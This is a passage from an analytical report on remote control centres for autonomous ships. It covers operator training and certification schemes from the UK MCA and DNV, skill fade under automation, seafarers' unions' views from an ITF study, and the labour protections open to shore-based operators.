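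Joint drills test whether the procedures on ship and shore fit together. On the feeder, the ROC could report smoke in the engine room, and the instructor could cut the data link five minutes later, leaving the crew to finish without help. The owner employs six mates, and a post ashore takes five or six operators, so drilling every pair of mate and operator, at one pair a month, would take up to three years for 36 pairs. The drills should therefore teach a procedure that works between two people who have never spoken. Paragraph 14.5.2 extends SOLAS's provisions on working language to the ROC, and a drill is a good way to test whether both teams can use that language under pressure.

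### Two ways to train and certify operators

The UK already has interim guidance for people who operate small uncrewed workboats, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Information concerning the training and competence of Remote Operators*. These operators need the same certificates as people doing the equivalent job on a crewed workboat. Before standing a watch they also need training in remote operation, distress radio, cyber security, the company's procedures, and the particular vessel and ROC. An annex lists skills for the course in remote operation, including these:

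| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Law and responsibility | Explain the liability of the master and the owner |
| Data links | Change to another link; decide which functions to keep when the link is weak |
| Sensors | Adjust cameras to the conditions; explain how screens can affect the judgement of distance |
| Navigation | Allow for delayed data when plotting the ship's position; plan points at which to abandon the voyage |
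| Transfers | Hand over the watch; move control to a back-up ROC |

The list is strong on problems that a bridge officer never meets, such as steering by a picture that arrives late. But ten of its 21 items on data links begin with "explain", and a trainee could pass those in a written test and still fail to act when the picture freezes. An examiner should therefore also cut the link during a simulator exercise.

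In the British scheme, the owner must find and fill any gaps in an operator's knowledge, skills and experience before their first watch. This makes sense for an owner that knows its own vessels, but one that is short of operators may have an incentive to judge them ready too soon.

DNV's scheme gives more of this work to outsiders. The classification society developed it with Kongsberg Maritime, the shipping group Wilhelmsen, the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. One of its two parts, *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021), is a standard that covers the operator's tasks and sets out a basic list of competencies. According to DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping*, these include handling emergencies, managing people and equipment in the centre, communicating with outside parties on the ship's behalf and working with automated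 systems. A standards catalogue now marks the 2021 edition as inactive, so owners may need to check for a newer one.

The second part, DNV's *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021), describes how an operator earns a certificate. A candidate completes a learning programme and practises in a control centre, then takes an examination. A certification body issues the certificate, which anyone can check if it is in DNV's online register. The scheme also covers recertification and skills the candidate already has.

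Relevant work in another industry can replace the practice period in the control centre if the candidate documents it and the assessors accept it. An air traffic controller might argue that years of watching several aircraft on a screen are good preparation. This substitution does not waive sea experience, and an Administration applying the MASS Code would still have to compare the candidate's qualifications with STCW.

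The quality of an examination depends on the examiner. DNV offers to certify the organisations that issue certificates, and its *Certification bodies and examination centres of persons* describes this as a guarantee that they grade against clearly defined criteria. Since DNV also certifies training centres, simulators and courses, it has a commercial interest in wide adoption of the scheme. A flag state could reasonably accept the certificates, but it should first watch some examinations.

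### An hour of steering a year

Passing an examination shows what a person could do on that day, but people gradually lose abilities they seldom use. Good automation makes this skill fade worse by giving people less to do, and, as Bainbridge pointed out, the cases left to them are the hard ones.

The feeder's three mates together navigate by hand for four hours a day, or 80 minutes each. With 180 days at sea a year, each gets 240 hours of practice, most of it routine. Suppose a later version sails without a crew, one operator on duty watches three ships, and each ship needs a person to steer for ten minutes once a month. That makes 36 takeovers a year, shared among the five or six people who fill the post. Each would steer for about 65 minutes a year, always in a situation the system couldn't handle.

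Simulator sessions could replace some of the practice that remote operators lose. Two hours a month would give each operator 24 hours a year, or 1.5 per cent of a 1,600-hour working year. That is a tenth of the mate's practice, but an instructor can fill it with failed sensors and awkward traffic. The right interval between sessions is unknown. Under the British guidance, operators should refresh their training "as required", and section 14.4 of the Code sets no interval either. An owner could compare intervals by giving some operators a session every month and others one every six months, then testing both groups with an unexpected emergency.

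Certificate renewal won't reveal a lack of practice in handling emergencies. STCW officers must renew their certificates at least every five years, commonly by showing 12 months of sea service in that period. Under paragraph 14.5.1, the Administration may count remote work in a ROC as equivalent to sea service. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency already considers remote watchkeeping for this purpose and suggests that owners record the operator's hours and watch duties. Owners should also record takeovers and simulator sessions, because an operator could accumulate thousands of hours without using the controls in an emergency.

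Under paragraph 14.5.1, an officer who qualifies at 23 and moves straight to a ROC could also renew at 28, 33 and 38 without going back to sea. After 15 years ashore, the certificate might still entitle the officer to take charge of a watch on a ship's bridge, unless the Administration had limited it to remote work.

### What seafarers' organisations expect and fear

Between December 2022 and May 2023, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) and two South Korean institutes collected views on autonomous ships from 17 representatives of seafarers' organisations in 14 countries. ITF's *The MASS Human Element* (2023) is an interview study, though people sometimes call it a survey of seafarers. Sixteen representatives gave online interviews that lasted 55 minutes on average, and one sent written answers. The researchers then sorted the answers by theme.

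The organisations have about 353,000 members, nearly a third of them in the Philippines, but the members themselves didn't answer any questions. The study is good evidence of what union leaders thought three years before the IMO adopted the Code, and weaker evidence of what deckhands think.

They mainly feared that many seafarers would lose their jobs. They also feared harder work and more isolation for those who stay aboard, because earlier technology had already reduced crew sizes. Some worried that crews would become too small to practise firefighting or abandoning ship as a group. Such small crews would also affect the Code's joint drills, since an operator ashore can raise an alarm but can't physically help fight a fire.

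The representatives objected to using technology mainly to cut crews, not to technology itself. One wanted robots to enter enclosed spaces, where seafarers can die. The representatives expected uncrewed and fully autonomous commercial ships to be at least ten years away, and many said 20. Reach Remote 1 was working without a crew sooner than that, although it is not a cargo ship.

The organisations wanted remote operators to have STCW qualifications and take extra courses, and they wanted displaced seafarers to have first claim on jobs in ROCs. They thought shipping companies and governments should pay. One organisation suggested that companies put some of the money they save on crews into a programme for displaced workers. Few of these ideas had reached negotiations with employers. Only two of the 14 organisations had a policy on autonomous ships, and eight had not discussed the subject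 with employers.

They also asked the IMO to analyse the gaps in existing training and revise STCW. One interviewee complained that a comprehensive review was due every ten years and that the last had been in 2010. The IMO has begun a new one. If it produces no standard for remote operators, the Code's minimum will still be based on qualifications designed for people working aboard ships.

### Is time at sea necessary?

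One of the ITF's interviewees said that the people in ROCs "have to be seafarers." The unions making this argument also have their members' jobs to protect, but researchers have offered support for it. Li and Yuen (2024), in *A human-centred review on maritime autonomous surfaces ships*, found studies suggesting that some traditional skills carry over to remote work, including "ship sense", a feel for how a vessel is moving and responding. An operator who has stood on a rolling deck may understand a roll angle on a screen better than one who hasn't.

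Local knowledge also helps an operator. The unions pointed out that some fishing nets carry transmitters like those ships use to broadcast their positions. On a chart display, an operator could mistake such a net for a small boat. Someone who has worked among fishing fleets is more likely to recognise the net and know which way the fishing boat will probably turn.

The simulator evidence described earlier is less favourable to the unions. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, navigators did no better overall than gamers when they had to step in. Kaarstad and colleagues found that some displays were particularly hard for novices, which suggests that good design can partly make up for missing experience. However, these exercises were short, and participants knew that something might happen. They tested whether people can deal with a problem in front of them, but were a poor test of whether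 they would sense trouble on a quiet night with no alarm.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating judgement as one skill. Simulators are probably better preparation for rare emergencies, because a mate may go for years without a fire or a blackout, while a trainee can practise both in one morning. Time at sea is better for learning to handle routine variation, such as how differently the same ship handles when full and when empty, because a simulator can reproduce only the variation its designers thought of.

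A fair test would compare experienced officers, newly qualified ones and people trained only ashore, after all three had taken the same course in remote operation. The scenarios should include several quiet hours and a danger that sets off no alarm. Until somebody runs such a test, it would be unwise to leave a person without sea experience alone in charge of a navigational watch.

Ratings need much less sea service than officers, so a company could form a mixed team. It could hire a gamer or a traffic controller, have them qualify as a rating, and seat them beside an experienced navigator who makes the decisions. This would meet the Code's minimum and show over time how much sea service matters.

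### Where will experienced operators come from?

The first ROCs can recruit from ships. Suppose a company has ten feeders, each with six mates, and replaces the mates with remote operators who watch three ships each. It has 60 experienced people for about 18 jobs. If operators stay for nine years on average, the company needs two new ones a year. If it wants each new operator to have spent five years at sea, ten people must be gaining that experience at any time. They would fill nearly all the mates' jobs on two crewed feeders.

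The company could keep crews on two ships, partly for training, or hire from competitors that still have crews. Hiring is cheaper, so many companies will prefer it, but it works only while enough others pay to keep and train crews. Governments could stop companies from avoiding this cost by requiring those with uncrewed ships to fund training places on crewed ones.

How soon the supply of officers becomes a problem depends partly on how many there are now, and estimates of the shortage differ widely. The ITF cites a forecast of a worldwide shortage of 147,500 seafarers by 2025, while Li and Yuen cite an estimated shortage of 26,240 certified officers. Both figures come from the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association. In either case, automation could ease the shortage at first and make it worse later, once fewer people learn the job at sea.

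Li and Yuen also report a forecast that autonomous shipping will create more jobs than it removes, especially in shipbuilding, but they want more evidence for it. Even if the forecast is right, shipyard work doesn't train navigators. Shore jobs may attract more women, including those who now avoid going to sea because of harassment and poor working conditions. But if the first certificate still requires a year aboard ship, they will have to face those conditions before they can work ashore.

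### A seafarer's certificate and an office worker's contract

The IMO has left remote operators' labour and social conditions to the International Labour Organization. Germany's draft still had a bracketed clause about considering national labour and social rules when operators fill posts in the manning document, but Chapter 14 of the adopted Code does not.

The main treaty on seafarers' working conditions, the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, defines a seafarer as someone who works on board a ship. On a plain reading, this excludes remote operators. They have little need for its provisions on cabins or travel home, but they might want its protection for wages if a shipping company collapses. British operators come under ordinary workplace law, even when the job requires a seafarer's certificate, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency refers their employers to the national rules on working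 time and display screens.

Protection will then depend on where the ROC is. If an owner moved the feeder's operators to a country with weaker labour law, their pay and job security could get worse even if the ship, its flag and their duties stayed the same. Some of the organisations in the ITF's study want a collective agreement specifically for autonomous ships, which could set common terms for people aboard and ashore.

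The choice of forum may help them. Governments make the decisions at the IMO, and nine of the 14 organisations had never dealt with the IMO on autonomous ships. At the International Labour Organization, representatives of seafarers and shipowners discuss maritime labour rules as equals with governments.
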